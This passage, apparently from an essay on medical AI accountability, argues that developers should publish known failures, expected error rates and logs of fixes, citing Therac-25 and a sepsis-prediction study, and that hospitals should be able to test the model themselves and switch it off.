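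The developer could also publish a list of known failures, with the conditions that trigger each one and what users should do. An entry such as "The assistant cannot read scanned letters" would have given doctors a reason to open those letters. Leveson and Turner describe Therac-25 users exchanging this kind of information at meetings and in newsletters because they were unhappy with what AECL told them. But publishing a list may shift some liability to clinicians under the learned intermediary rule, which is a reason to treat the list as a supplement to repairs, as ISO 14971 does with warnings.

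A published error rate would help people judge a single failure. If the developer says to expect two unsafe renewals a week, a single one doesn't show that the assistant has become worse. At that rate, five or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 19, so that many would be worth investigating. This works only if the hospital can detect unsafe renewals.

The developer should also record what it did about each report. *FeedbackLogs* (2023) proposes a format that links feedback to the resulting changes, the stage of development at which the developer made them, and their measured effect. A hospital could use such a log to check whether the developer had fixed a reported fault or only guessed at its cause, as AECL did with the switch in Hamilton.

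Some safeguards work even if the developer never admits an error. Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) reports that, after the sepsis study, Singh called for more models that outsiders can easily test and that hospitals can turn off if they aren't useful. A hospital that has its own test results and can turn the model off can protect its patients while the developer's figures are still in dispute.
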